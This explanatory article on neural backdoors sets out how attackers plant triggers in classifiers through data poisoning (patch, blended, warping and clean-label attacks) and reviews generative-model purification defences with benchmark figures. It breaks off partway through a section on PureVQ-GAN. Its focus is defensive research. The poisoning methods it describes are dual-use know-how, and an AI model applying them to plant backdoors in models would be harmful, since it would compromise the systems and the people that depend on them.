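# Removing neural backdoors with generative models and adversarial unlearning

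## What is a neural backdoor, and where can it be removed?

A neural backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, it produces the output the attacker wants. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In the usual attack, the classifier gives every picture with the trigger the same label, called the target class.

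Training a network takes a lot of data and computing time, so developers collect pictures from many sources, hire a cloud service to run the training, or download a finished network and adapt it. Each of these gives an attacker a chance to plant a backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could deliver a network that passes its buyer's tests but misbehaves when the input contains a trigger the supplier chose.

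Defenders have since tried many ways of removing backdoors, and two families of methods stand out. One uses generative models, which are networks that learn to produce realistic samples of a given kind of data. The other, adversarial unlearning, searches for changes to a picture that make the network misclassify it, then retrains the network to give the true label despite those changes.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

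Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies as speed limits, and added them to the training data. The resulting network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. It also classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

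Nothing about the training procedure has to change for this to work. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to shrink a loss, which measures how far its answers lie from the labels. Poisoned examples count towards the loss like any others. On average, each picture x with true label y contributes

(1 − r) · L(f(x), y) + r · L(f(T(x)), t)

where f is the network, L the loss, T(x) the same picture with the trigger applied, t the target class and r the poison ratio, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Both terms can be small at once. The square appears on every poisoned picture and on almost no other, so weights that detect it lower the second term and barely disturb the first.

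Gu and colleagues found such a detector inside their traffic-sign networks. In the last layer that extracts visual features, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved as before. The detector still worked after the researchers retrained the final layers on clean Swedish road signs. Accuracy was then 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. In a network without the backdoor that went through the same retraining, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

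An example with invented numbers shows how researchers measure a backdoor attack. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 road-sign photographs, and the attacker takes 500 that do not show speed limits, pastes the square on them and relabels them "speed limit". The poison ratio is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The buyer then tests the network on 2,000 clean photographs. It classifies 1,900 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%, about the same as that of a network without a backdoor.

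We then paste the yellow square on the 2,000 test photographs. We exclude the 400 that show speed limit signs, because "speed limit" is the correct label for those even without the square. The network labels 1,552 of the remaining 1,600 as speed limits, an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%. The buyer's own test could not have caught this, because none of its photographs had a yellow square.

### Kinds of trigger

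The yellow square is a patch trigger, which overwrites a small group of pixels, and researchers now call this kind of attack "BadNets". For a blended trigger, the attacker mixes a second image or random noise into the whole picture at low strength. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports an ASR above 97% from only 115 poisoned examples of this kind.

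*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the picture slightly, moving its pixels along a smooth, fixed warping field, without adding anything to it. People asked to tell altered pictures from genuine ones were wrong 28% of the time with WaNet, and less than 8% of the time with each of the older triggers in the comparison. During training, the attacker also includes pictures with other, random warps and their true labels, so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor.

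An input-specific trigger differs from image to image. The Input-Aware attack, for example, trains a second network to generate a trigger for each image, so a defender cannot count on finding one pattern that works on every image. WaNet and Input-Aware both require the attacker to run the training, while patch and blended triggers only require the attacker to add altered images to someone else's dataset.

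All these attacks normally relabel the poisoned pictures, so someone looking through the data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Clean-label attacks avoid that risk by altering only pictures that already belong to the target class. One such attack, SIG, overlays them with faint sinusoidal stripes. Clean-label attacks are difficult because the pictures already contain the features that identify their class, so the network can classify them without learning the trigger. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) had to poison around 70% of the target class before an arbitrary trigger worked on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their own method first optimises the trigger to resemble the network's representation of the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, poisoning 0.05% of the training data then caused the network to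 assign 85.81% of triggered test pictures to the target class, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks at the same poison ratio.

An attack is "all-to-all" if it aims to give each class its own wrong label, whatever the trigger looks like. In the handwritten-digit version by Gu and colleagues, a 3 with the trigger is classified as a 4, a 4 as a 5, and so on. Every class is a target, so the attack causes problems for any defence that looks for one suspicious class.

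### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

A defence should lower ASR while preserving clean accuracy. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered pictures that receive their true label, which neither of those numbers measures. Like ASR, it excludes pictures whose true class is the target class. ASR and recovered accuracy add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered pictures that the network puts in some other wrong class.

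The invented road-sign test set can illustrate this, if 400 of its 2,000 photographs show stop signs.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) | 1,552 of 1,600 (97%) | 32 of 1,600 (2%) |
| Well repaired | 1,860 of 2,000 (93%) | 32 of 1,600 (2%) | 1,456 of 1,600 (91%) |
| Answers "stop" to everything | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 0 of 1,600 (0%) | 400 of 1,600 (25%) |

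The useless network in the last row has the best ASR of the three. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a real experiment. It applied Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence that reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the network against it, to a Tiny ImageNet network with a BadNets backdoor. ASR fell from 99.98% to 0.42%, but clean accuracy also fell from 45.4% to 5.05%, so the network stopped sending triggered images to the target class because it could barely classify images at all.

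Anyone who reports clean accuracy will catch that case, but another from the same researchers' experiments is harder to spot. They tested two defences, Neural Cleanse and their own method, SAU, on a network that classified German road signs and carried an Input-Aware backdoor.

| Road-sign network | Clean accuracy | ASR | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any defence | 96.03% | 76.69% | 22.35% |
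| After Neural Cleanse | 96.71% | 0.02% | 94.22% |
| After SAU | 96.48% | 0.01% | 11.34% |

The two repaired networks score almost the same on the first two measures, but one classifies nearly all triggered signs correctly, while the other misclassifies almost nine in ten, which is worse than before the repair. Any wrong label counts as an error, including when a stop sign is classified as some third sign instead of a speed limit.

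Summary scores can hide the problem further. One popular score, the defence effectiveness rate, subtracts the drop in clean accuracy from the drop in ASR and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. The badly damaged Tiny ImageNet network scores 79.6. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a companion score in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences. It replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in recovered accuracy, and the same network scores about 32. They also observe that triggered pictures are harder to recover on datasets with more classes, presumably because there are more possible wrong answers.

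### Three places to intervene

A defender can act on the training data, on each input as it arrives, or on the weights of the trained network. The choice depends largely on what the defender has access to.

Defences that act on the training data require access to that data, including the poisoned examples, and control over the training run. The defender can then look for suspicious examples and discard or repair them, or train in a way that keeps the backdoor from forming. Some methods also need a few examples known to be clean. These defences don't help someone who downloads a trained network, which is why Nguyen and Tran set them aside.

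A defender who cannot access the training data or the weights can still alter the inputs. In this approach, called purification, a generative model reworks each image before the network receives it, to try to destroy any trigger. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) assumes about as little access as possible. The defender cannot inspect the network or its training data and does not know which images carry triggers, so every image is purified. The defender does need an outside model, in this case an image tagger, that the attacker has not tampered with. The backdoor stays in the network, so the protection lasts only as long as the inputs are purified.

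Repairing the weights requires the network itself and a clean set, a small collection of correctly labelled examples that the defender trusts. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class. Adversarial unlearning is designed for this setting, and its leading method, I-BAU, was introduced in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The defender cannot train an accurate replacement on the clean set alone because the set is far too small. Wei and colleagues, for example, allow the defender 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10.

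### Clean inputs, triggers and worst-case perturbations

The phrase "generative model" causes confusion in this field because it does not specify what the model generates. In purification, the model generates clean inputs. It learns what ordinary pictures look like, and the defender uses it to make a suspect picture more like them. The defender can get this model from an unrelated source, and it needs no information about the backdoored network.

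In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) instead model a distribution of triggers. They planted a backdoor with a single 3 × 3 pixel pattern, then repeatedly tried to reconstruct that pattern from the network, using different random starting points. The attempts produced a continuous family of working patterns, many with a higher attack success rate than the original, so they wanted to capture the whole family. The generator has no example triggers to learn from, so it has to learn from the backdoored network's responses to the patterns it proposes. Clean pictures are used only as backgrounds for testing these patterns.

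Adversarial unlearning does not have to model a distribution. I-BAU searches for a worst-case perturbation, the single change within a size limit that most increases the network's error across the clean set. Because the defender does not know the target class, the search counts any wrong label as a success. The perturbation it finds may therefore act like the attacker's trigger without looking like it. It may also have nothing to do with the attacker, because networks that were never backdoored have such perturbations too. Gu and colleagues compare these to bugs rather than backdoors, and the search has no built-in way to distinguish the two.

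## How does a generative model of clean images strip a trigger from an input?

Purification assumes that an image containing a trigger is mostly ordinary and that only the trigger is out of place, like a yellow square on a photograph of a stop sign. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) argue in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* that this holds for triggers in general. The ordinary content resembles what a generative model saw in training, while mosaic patches or coloured noise probably never appeared in the training data.

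A generative model trained on clean pictures learns a distribution that gives high probability to pictures like them and low probability to others, including those with a trigger. If the model moves a triggered picture to a similar but more probable one, the trigger square should disappear and the sign should stay. The backdoored network should then give the purified picture the same label as the original without the trigger, so recovered accuracy is the most direct measure of success.

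The purifier can fail by changing the image too little to disable the trigger, or so much that the image becomes something else.

### Diffusion purification step by step

Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the developer takes a clean picture x₀, adds random noise in many small steps (often 1,000), and trains the network to predict that noise. The picture after t steps is

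x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and ᾱ_t is a number that starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as t grows. The first term is a faded copy of the picture and the second is the noise on top of it.

To generate a picture from scratch, the model starts with pure noise and works backwards. At each step the network predicts the noise ε_t in the current picture, and the model subtracts part of it:

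x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_t) + σ_t · z

Here α_t is the ratio of ᾱ_t to ᾱ_(t−1), z is a small dose of fresh noise, and σ_t sets its size.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which runs only the last part of this process. The defender picks a step t* well short of the end and uses the first formula to add noise to the suspect picture up to t*. The defender then uses the second formula to denoise the picture back to step 0 and passes the result to the classifier. DiffPure was originally designed to stop adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too faint to notice that make an ordinary network err.

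The noise submerges the perturbation, and the denoising then pulls the picture towards clean ones, because the model learned from clean pictures only, as *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) explains. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, worked out the effect of the noise for backdoors. They compared a clean picture x^c with its triggered copy x^p after both had received t steps of noise. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when two distributions are hard to tell apart:

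KL_t = ½ · ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖x^c − x^p‖²

The divergence shrinks with every step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a schedule in which 1 − ᾱ_t is 0.012 after 30 steps and 0.606 after 300, so the divergence falls by a factor of about 127 between those two points.

However, the formula holds for any two pictures, so noise that makes a triggered stop sign hard to tell from a clean one also makes a stop sign hard to tell from a speed limit sign. This means t* has to be large enough to hide the trigger but small enough to preserve the content. For adversarial examples, DiffPure needs to add noise for only 7.5% to 15% of the full number of steps, according to *LightPure* (2024). When Lee and Kim raised the number of steps from 30 to 300 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell continuously, while accuracy under attack rose at first.

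Yang and colleagues measured the same trade-off on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. These are averages over five attacks with faint triggers, including Blended and WaNet.

| Steps of noise | Clean accuracy | ASR | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.07% | 27.58% | 62.48% |
| 10 | 91.22% | 12.96% | 78.69% |
| 20 | 90.65% | 1.73% | 86.43% |
| 30 | 86.77% | 1.71% | 84.56% |
| 40 | 82.30% | 1.72% | 83.01% |

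After 20 steps the triggers have almost stopped working, and further noise only damages the pictures.

### Why DiffPure leaves visible patches in place

The divergence also depends on ‖x^c − x^p‖², which measures the size of the attacker's change. On a pixel scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), the adversarial perturbations in Lee and Kim's tests shift each value by at most 0.063. After 30 steps the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is enough to hide them. A white square on a black background shifts each value it covers by 2. After 300 steps, twice the most that DiffPure normally needs, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.78, but the faded square still differs from its background by about 1.26. At DiffPure's usual setting the square is therefore still visible when denoising begins, and the model restores it with the rest of the image. Enough noise to hide the square would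 also hide much of the sign, and the model would have to invent a replacement.

In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) saw both problems when they ran DiffPure on backdoored networks. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, DiffPure lowered ASR from 99% to about 16%, while their own method brought it below 1%. Trigger patterns remained visible in the purified pictures, and the diffusion model had also altered important details, such as facial features in a face recognition dataset and the digits on road signs. The model worked at 256 × 256 pixels, so they first enlarged the small pictures. This turned a 3 × 3 patch into a block 24 pixels wide, which was probably harder to remove.

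Denoising can sometimes disable a visible patch, though. Yang and colleagues found that adding 20 steps of noise and then denoising lowered the attack success rate of a 3 × 3 BadNets patch to 6.61%, presumably because the network had learned an exact pattern and small changes spoiled it. The same treatment left the success rate of SIG, whose stripes cover the whole picture, at 92.33%.

### Finding the trigger and refilling the region

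Some purifiers replace only the part of the picture that seems to hold the trigger. Februus, which Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe published in 2020, finds that part with GradCAM, a technique that uses the network's gradients to score how much each region contributed to the label. In a triggered picture the label is the target class, so the highest-scoring region should contain the trigger. Februus cuts out that region and fills the hole with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real pictures.

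GradCAM needs the network's weights, so Februus can't protect someone who can only access the network through an online service. Februus also needs a threshold for how much of the image to cut, and in a clean picture the highest-scoring region is usually the object. Sun and colleagues retested Februus with newer versions of GradCAM. Against a trigger of one coloured pixel on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 improved clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.3% but also raised ASR from 7.8% to 33.0%. On faces, clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to about 65%, even though they picked the best threshold for each attack, which a real defender could not do.

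BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of pictures. It divides the picture into a 14 × 14 grid, hides three quarters of the cells at random and restores them from the rest. It does this 25 times and gives each cell two scores. The first measures how much the restored cell differs from the original, since the autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce a trigger from its surroundings. The second counts how often the suspect network's label for the picture changed when that cell was hidden. The first score is better at revealing large triggers, and the second is better for small ones.

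Both scores are still noisy, so BDMAE runs ten more rounds in which it hides groups of high-scoring cells, favouring adjacent ones because triggers tend to be continuous. It raises the scores of the hidden cells if the label changes and lowers them if it doesn't. Finally, it averages the two scores, replaces the cells that score above each of several thresholds, and blends the resulting images. It never replaces more than a quarter of the picture. The procedure needs only the network's labels, not its weights.

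On CIFAR-10, BDMAE lowered clean accuracy by about one point. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, even with the larger of two autoencoders. Recovered accuracy was higher, at 73.9%. One likely reason for the lower clean accuracy is that hiding the main object changes the predicted label just as hiding a trigger does, so BDMAE removes parts of the object when there is no trigger to find.

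The search also assumes that the trigger sits in one small area. When Shi and colleagues tested BDMAE on CIFAR-10, ASR fell from 99.98% to 1.12% for a BadNets patch, but only from 99.96% to 99.88% for a blended trigger, which covers the whole image.

### Blurring first, then restoring

Shi and colleagues' own method, ZIP, doesn't look for the trigger at all. It blurs the whole picture and uses a diffusion model to put back the lost detail. The blur, written A, replaces each block of pixels, for example 2 × 2, with its average. The opposite operation, A†, copies the average back to every pixel in the block. Any picture then splits exactly into two parts:

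x = A†A x + (I − A†A) x

The first part holds the block averages and the second the detail inside the blocks. ZIP takes the averages from the suspect picture and generates the detail itself. It starts from pure noise, and at each step it corrects the current picture x_t before denoising further:

x̂_t = √ᾱ_t · A†x^A + (I − A†A) x_t + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · A†A ε_t

where x^A is the blurred suspect picture. The first term inserts its block averages, faded to match step t. The second keeps the detail generated so far, and the third adds the right amount of noise to the averages. Towards the end ZIP relaxes the correction and lets the diffusion model work more freely.

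If an attacker sets one pixel to 0.9 in a block of four dark pixels with brightness 0.1, the block's average rises to 0.3. The correction keeps the average at 0.3, but the diffusion model determines how that brightness is spread, and four slightly lighter pixels are more probable than one bright dot. The trigger's shape disappears, but its added brightness remains. Shi and colleagues prove that the output of the basic method contains A†A p, a blurred copy of the trigger p, so the defence depends on the network not responding to that copy.

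Blurring alone removes much of the trigger's effect. Across three attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.56% to 8.64%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 82.62% to 51.98%. Adding the diffusion model reduced ASR further to 5.87%, and raised clean accuracy to 77.23% and recovered accuracy from 48.25% to 72.47%.

The best strength of blur depends on the trigger. On Imagenette, a ten-class dataset of larger photographs, 2 × 2 blocks left a blended trigger with an attack success rate of 26.11%. Blocks of 4 × 4 lowered that to 8.35%, and 8 × 8 blocks to 7.69%, but moving from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 also reduced recovered accuracy from 78.36% to 67.13%. The main results for Imagenette use 2 × 2 blocks against BadNets and 4 × 4 blocks against the other attacks. Choosing the block size this way requires knowing the attack, though it made little difference here because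 4 × 4 blocks do almost as well against BadNets.

ZIP did less well in an outside test. *BadToken* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack on models that answer questions about pictures, reports that ZIP only partly weakened the attack. Patch triggers in particular often kept enough of their features to activate the backdoor.

### Weak noise everywhere, strong noise where needed

Yang and colleagues based SampDetox on a study of ten attacks on CIFAR-10. For 200 triggered images per attack, they measured how visible the trigger was and how much random noise the image could take before the network stopped assigning it the target class. Every trigger that withstood a lot of noise was conspicuous, while faint triggers such as WaNet's stopped working after only a little noise.

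The method works in two stages. It first adds 20 steps of noise to the whole picture and denoises it to remove faint triggers. It then compares the result with the original around each pixel. A diffusion model reproduces unfamiliar content less accurately than familiar content, so the largest differences should mark a conspicuous trigger. The method adds noise to each pixel in proportion to that difference, up to 120 steps, and denoises the picture again. Ordinary regions get little extra noise, so they keep their content.

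Defending against strong triggers required the second stage. SIG's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 92.33% after the first stage to 11.03% after both, and recovered accuracy rose from 9.48% to 65.06%. For TrojanNN, which in this test used a picture of a white apple as its trigger, ASR fell from 46.86% to 1.86%.

Yang and colleagues also tried to beat their own defence by adding noise to the poisoned images during training, so that the trigger would work despite noise. SampDetox still kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 6%. The added noise weakened the WaNet attack itself, which at the highest noise level succeeded only 1.36% of the time without any defence.

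A trigger made of natural images was harder to remove. The composite attack CBA joins two natural pictures, and their combination is the trigger. SampDetox lowered ASR from 90.17% to 37.28% and reached a recovered accuracy of only 38.45%. Purification assumes that the trigger lies outside the distribution of clean images, which is false here because each half is ordinary content that a diffusion model would be expected to preserve.

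Clean accuracy also depends on which clean images the diffusion model was trained on. On a face recognition task with a BadNets trigger, SampDetox kept clean accuracy at 92.06% when its diffusion model was trained on the same faces, but only 55.47% when it was trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Both models destroyed the trigger, leaving ASR below 2%, but the ImageNet model could not redraw the faces accurately.

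### Guiding the restoration with a description

A diffusion model that restores a blurred picture has to infer the missing content. SemPurify, the method of Yu and colleagues, reduces the guesswork by describing the picture before blurring it. An image tagger called RAM produces a list of words for what the picture shows, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture finer visual features. SemPurify then blurs the picture and passes it, along with the tags and embeddings, to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. The blurred picture fixes the layout, the tags specify the content, and the embeddings supply detail.

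This helps only if the trigger doesn't also fool the tagger. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a patch on an image of a church makes the backdoored network answer "dog". The patch added "daylight" and "lead to" to the tags, but nothing about dogs. The tagger wasn't trained on the poisoned data, so it never learned to associate the patch with dogs.

The embeddings matter more than the tags. Against BadNets on Imagenette, recovered accuracy was 69.22% with tags alone, 83.36% with embeddings alone and 83.18% with both. Tags were useful when the trigger was itself a picture. With a cartoon elephant blended into the photograph, adding tags to the embeddings raised recovered accuracy from 72.58% to 77.65%.

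### How the purifiers compare

Yu and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of these methods. They planted backdoors in classifiers for CIFAR-10, German road signs and Imagenette, using a 5% poison ratio and five attacks:

- BadNets, with a small random patch
- PhysicalBA, a patch attack built to withstand changes such as shrinking the picture
- Blended, with random noise mixed into the picture
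- Semantic Blended, with a cartoon mixed in
- WaNet, which bends the picture slightly

They then purified the test pictures with SemPurify and five other methods. One of these, ShrinkPad, shrinks the picture and pads it back to size. Another, DataElixir, combines a detector with a diffusion model. It can also clean training data, but here they used it only on test pictures. None of the methods could use the network's internals or clean data from the task.

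Each cell below gives clean accuracy / ASR / recovered accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five attacks. The times are for Imagenette images on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Road signs | Imagenette | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36 / 99.89 / 10.08 | 98.08 / 99.77 / 5.90 | 86.15 / 89.92 / 18.82 | – |
| ShrinkPad | 65.30 / 21.86 / 43.48 | 51.44 / 8.45 / 44.69 | 77.78 / 20.29 / 58.53 | 0.005 |
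| BDMAE | 88.27 / 40.32 / 45.92 | 97.34 / 26.23 / 65.74 | 80.66 / 35.66 / 44.79 | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 75.66 / 2.73 / 71.71 | 81.30 / 6.77 / 75.29 | 81.25 / 6.61 / 78.79 | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 88.57 / 1.32 / 68.94 | 94.83 / 13.62 / 34.34 | 86.25 / 34.37 / 55.73 | 15.29 |
| SampDetox | 78.13 / 0.90 / 74.45 | 51.94 / 5.27 / 46.98 | 85.65 / 29.44 / 59.05 | 12.21 |
| SemPurify | 86.29 / 1.19 / 85.00 | 90.81 / 2.35 / 85.76 | 83.71 / 3.18 / 82.57 | 0.51 |

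ASR and recovered accuracy can add up to more than 100% here because Yu and colleagues evidently include images that truly belong to the target class when they calculate recovered accuracy. An undefended CIFAR-10 network therefore has a recovered accuracy of about 10%.

SampDetox has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10, and DataElixir's is nearly as low as SemPurify's. Recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images classified correctly, ranks the defences differently. After DataElixir, only about 1% of triggered images are assigned the target class, but 31% are misclassified overall. ZIP's ASR is twice DataElixir's, yet the model classifies more triggered images correctly after ZIP.

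Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this problem either. With a BadNets trigger on road signs, DataElixir has good scores for clean accuracy (94.38%) and attack success rate (2.49%), but its recovered accuracy is 41.73%, compared with 92.77% for SemPurify. Pictures that DataElixir's detector classifies as harmless skip the diffusion model, and clean accuracy mostly reflects those pictures, while the damage is confined to triggered ones.

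Some methods also failed almost completely against particular attacks, which the averages don't show. BDMAE lowered ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.66% for BadNets but left it at 97.00% for Semantic Blended. SampDetox did very well against BadNets on Imagenette, but its ASR against Blended was 97.71%. SemPurify's highest ASR in the 15 tests was 7.33%.

SemPurify has the highest average recovered accuracy on all three datasets, but Yu and colleagues, who developed it, ran the tests, and the set-up can greatly affect the results. For BadNets on road signs, they report a clean accuracy of 54.83% with SampDetox, while Yang and colleagues had reported 94.56%. The classifiers differed, but the main reason is probably that Yang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained for each dataset, which the later comparison does not allow. Yang and colleagues saw a drop of about the same size when they purified faces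 with an ImageNet model. Yu and colleagues also report two recovered accuracies for SemPurify against WaNet on Imagenette, 82.34% in the main comparison and 76.91% in the test of tags and embeddings. Using the lower figure would reduce SemPurify's Imagenette average to about 81.5%, still higher than ZIP's.

One of two further tests beyond ordinary classifiers used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and BadCLIP, an attack that plants a faint trigger in it. On Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, SemPurify lowered ASR from 99.30% to 3.20%, with a recovered accuracy of 93.30%. SampDetox did almost as well, with 4.08% and 92.11%. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, even ShrinkPad lowered ASR from 98.30% to 0.90% and recovered 91.00%, close to SemPurify's 91.30%, but it left ASR at 47.90% on Oxford Pets.

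The other test used a model that sharpens low-resolution pictures, with a backdoor that made it output an image of a black bug. SemPurify reduced the output's similarity to the bug image from 0.86 to 0.20, where 1 means identical. The similarity of ordinary outputs to the correct picture also fell, from 0.89 to 0.78.

### The network keeps its backdoor

Purification leaves the backdoor in place, so the defender has to purify every input for as long as the network is in use. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. SemPurify lowers it by about three points on CIFAR-10 and seven on road signs.

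Purification can also be slow. At the speeds in the table, purifying a million Imagenette pictures on one processor would take about six days with SemPurify and 141 days with SampDetox. However, SemPurify needs 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than three times as much as any of the other methods. *BDFirewall* (2025) says the two main weaknesses of earlier purifiers are that they require a lot of computation and often remove the trigger incompletely.

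Some of the computation is avoidable. Yang and colleagues cut SampDetox's time from 0.50 to 0.07 seconds per image in their own tests, with almost no change in accuracy, by using a sampler that skips most of the denoising steps. Shi and colleagues suggest tiling small images into one large one, so that a model built for 256 × 256 pixels can purify 64 CIFAR-10 images at once. *Lite-BD* (2026) replaces the diffusion model with a network that needs less computation and restores detail by enlarging the image.

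Another way to save time is to purify only the images that a fast detector flags, as Shi and colleagues propose for inputs that arrive one at a time. This also avoids damaging clean images, but any trigger the detector misses reaches the network intact. DataElixir uses this approach, and the blended trigger on Imagenette still had an attack success rate of 96.66% against it.

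## Can generative models clean the training data before the backdoor is learned?

A defender who has the training data before training starts can purify it once instead of purifying each input to the trained network. If purification succeeds, the network never learns the trigger and needs no input purifier, and the purified data can be reused to train other networks.

Training data brings a new problem because each example also has a label, which purifying the picture doesn't correct. A poisoned example adds L(f(T(x)), t) to the training loss, where T(x) is the picture with the trigger and t is the target class. A perfect purifier turns T(x) back into x, which changes this term to L(f(x), t). In a clean-label attack, t is the true label of x, so the result is an ordinary, useful example. In a BadNets attack, t is wrong, so the network trains on mislabelled pictures, such as stop signs without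 the trigger labelled "speed limit". These examples can't create a backdoor without the trigger, but enough of them will lower clean accuracy.

An imperfect purifier can also do more harm when cleaning training data than at test time. By test time, the network has already learned a specific trigger, and small changes to a picture may spoil it. During training, if many pictures with the same label keep a similar trace of the trigger, the network can learn that trace instead. The attacker's original trigger may then be close enough to the trace to activate the backdoor.

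### Lowering a picture's energy

*PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang et al., 2024) deals mainly with clean-label attacks such as Narcissus, which changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 in the paper's main tests.

One version of PureGen uses an energy-based model, a network that assigns each picture x a single number, its energy G(x). The energy defines a probability:

p(x) = exp(−G(x)) / Z

Low energy means high probability. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is too hard to compute for pictures, but purification uses only the change in energy between similar pictures, which Z doesn't affect. During training, the developer lowers the energy of real pictures and raises the energy of pictures sampled from the model. Bhat and colleagues found that after this training, poisoned pictures had much higher energy than clean ones.

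To purify a picture, PureGen repeats a step known as a Langevin update:

x_(τ+Δτ) = x_τ − Δτ · ∇G(x_τ) + √(2Δτ) · ε

The gradient ∇G points in the direction of the pixel change that raises the energy fastest, so subtracting it lowers the energy. Δτ sets the step size, and ε is fresh Gaussian noise.

After enough of these steps, the picture would be a random sample from p(x), unrelated to the original. This would remove the trigger, but the label would no longer fit. PureGen therefore stops early. The energy function has many valleys, each containing similar pictures. An attacker who can shift each value by only 8 levels can push a picture of a horse up the side of its valley, but not over the ridge into a valley of dogs. The first few hundred updates bring the picture back down and replace the attacker's additions with details typical of horses. Crossing a ridge takes much longer, because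 the noise has to carry the picture uphill by chance.

The purified picture of the horse does not exactly match the original, but in the tests, after about 150 updates, a purified picture was closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. According to *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021), energy-based purification of inputs typically took more than 1,000 updates.

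The second version of PureGen uses a diffusion model, which adds 75 steps of noise to each picture and then removes it. Bhat and colleagues trained this model on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise steps. As a result, it can't generate realistic pictures from pure noise, but it restores slightly noisy ones better. Against a stronger form of Narcissus, which changes pixel values by up to 16 levels, a network trained on the cleaned pictures had a clean accuracy of 91.04% and an ASR of 7.14%. With a diffusion model trained on all 1,000 steps, the figures were 90.11% and 9.12%.

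For the main tests, Bhat and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training pictures, purified the whole training set and trained a classifier on it. They added the trigger to unpurified test pictures, so the ASR measures the backdoor in the network itself. They repeated this with each of the ten classes as the target. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy / average ASR / ASR for the worst target class, in per cent.

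| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 / 43.95 / 93.59 | 86.32 / 62.06 / 90.79 |
| JPEG compression | 92.94 / 1.78 / 4.13 | 81.06 / 18.89 / 92.12 |
| PureGen, energy-based | 92.92 / 1.39 / 2.50 | 82.37 / 7.73 / 29.48 |
| PureGen, diffusion | 90.99 / 1.64 / 2.83 | 79.35 / 4.76 / 7.74 |

These were the best results of their time, but on CIFAR-10 ordinary JPEG compression did almost as well and required almost no computation. The generative models were clearly better only on CINIC-10, where JPEG failed completely for at least one target class.

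Purifying CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes with the energy-based model and 70 minutes with the diffusion model, on hardware that needed about an hour to train the classifier. Training the generative models took additional time, but they don't have to be trained on the same kind of images they purify. An energy-based model trained on photographs of flowers or faces still purified CIFAR-10 with only a slight loss of accuracy. The loss was larger with a diffusion model trained this way.

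### Rebuilding pictures from a codebook

*PureVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), by a team that shares several members with PureGen's, replaces the many small updates with a single pass through a network. An encoder turns a 32 × 32 picture into an 8 × 8 grid with a list of 256 numbers in each cell. The method then replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 lists learned during training, and a decoder redraws the picture from those entries alone.

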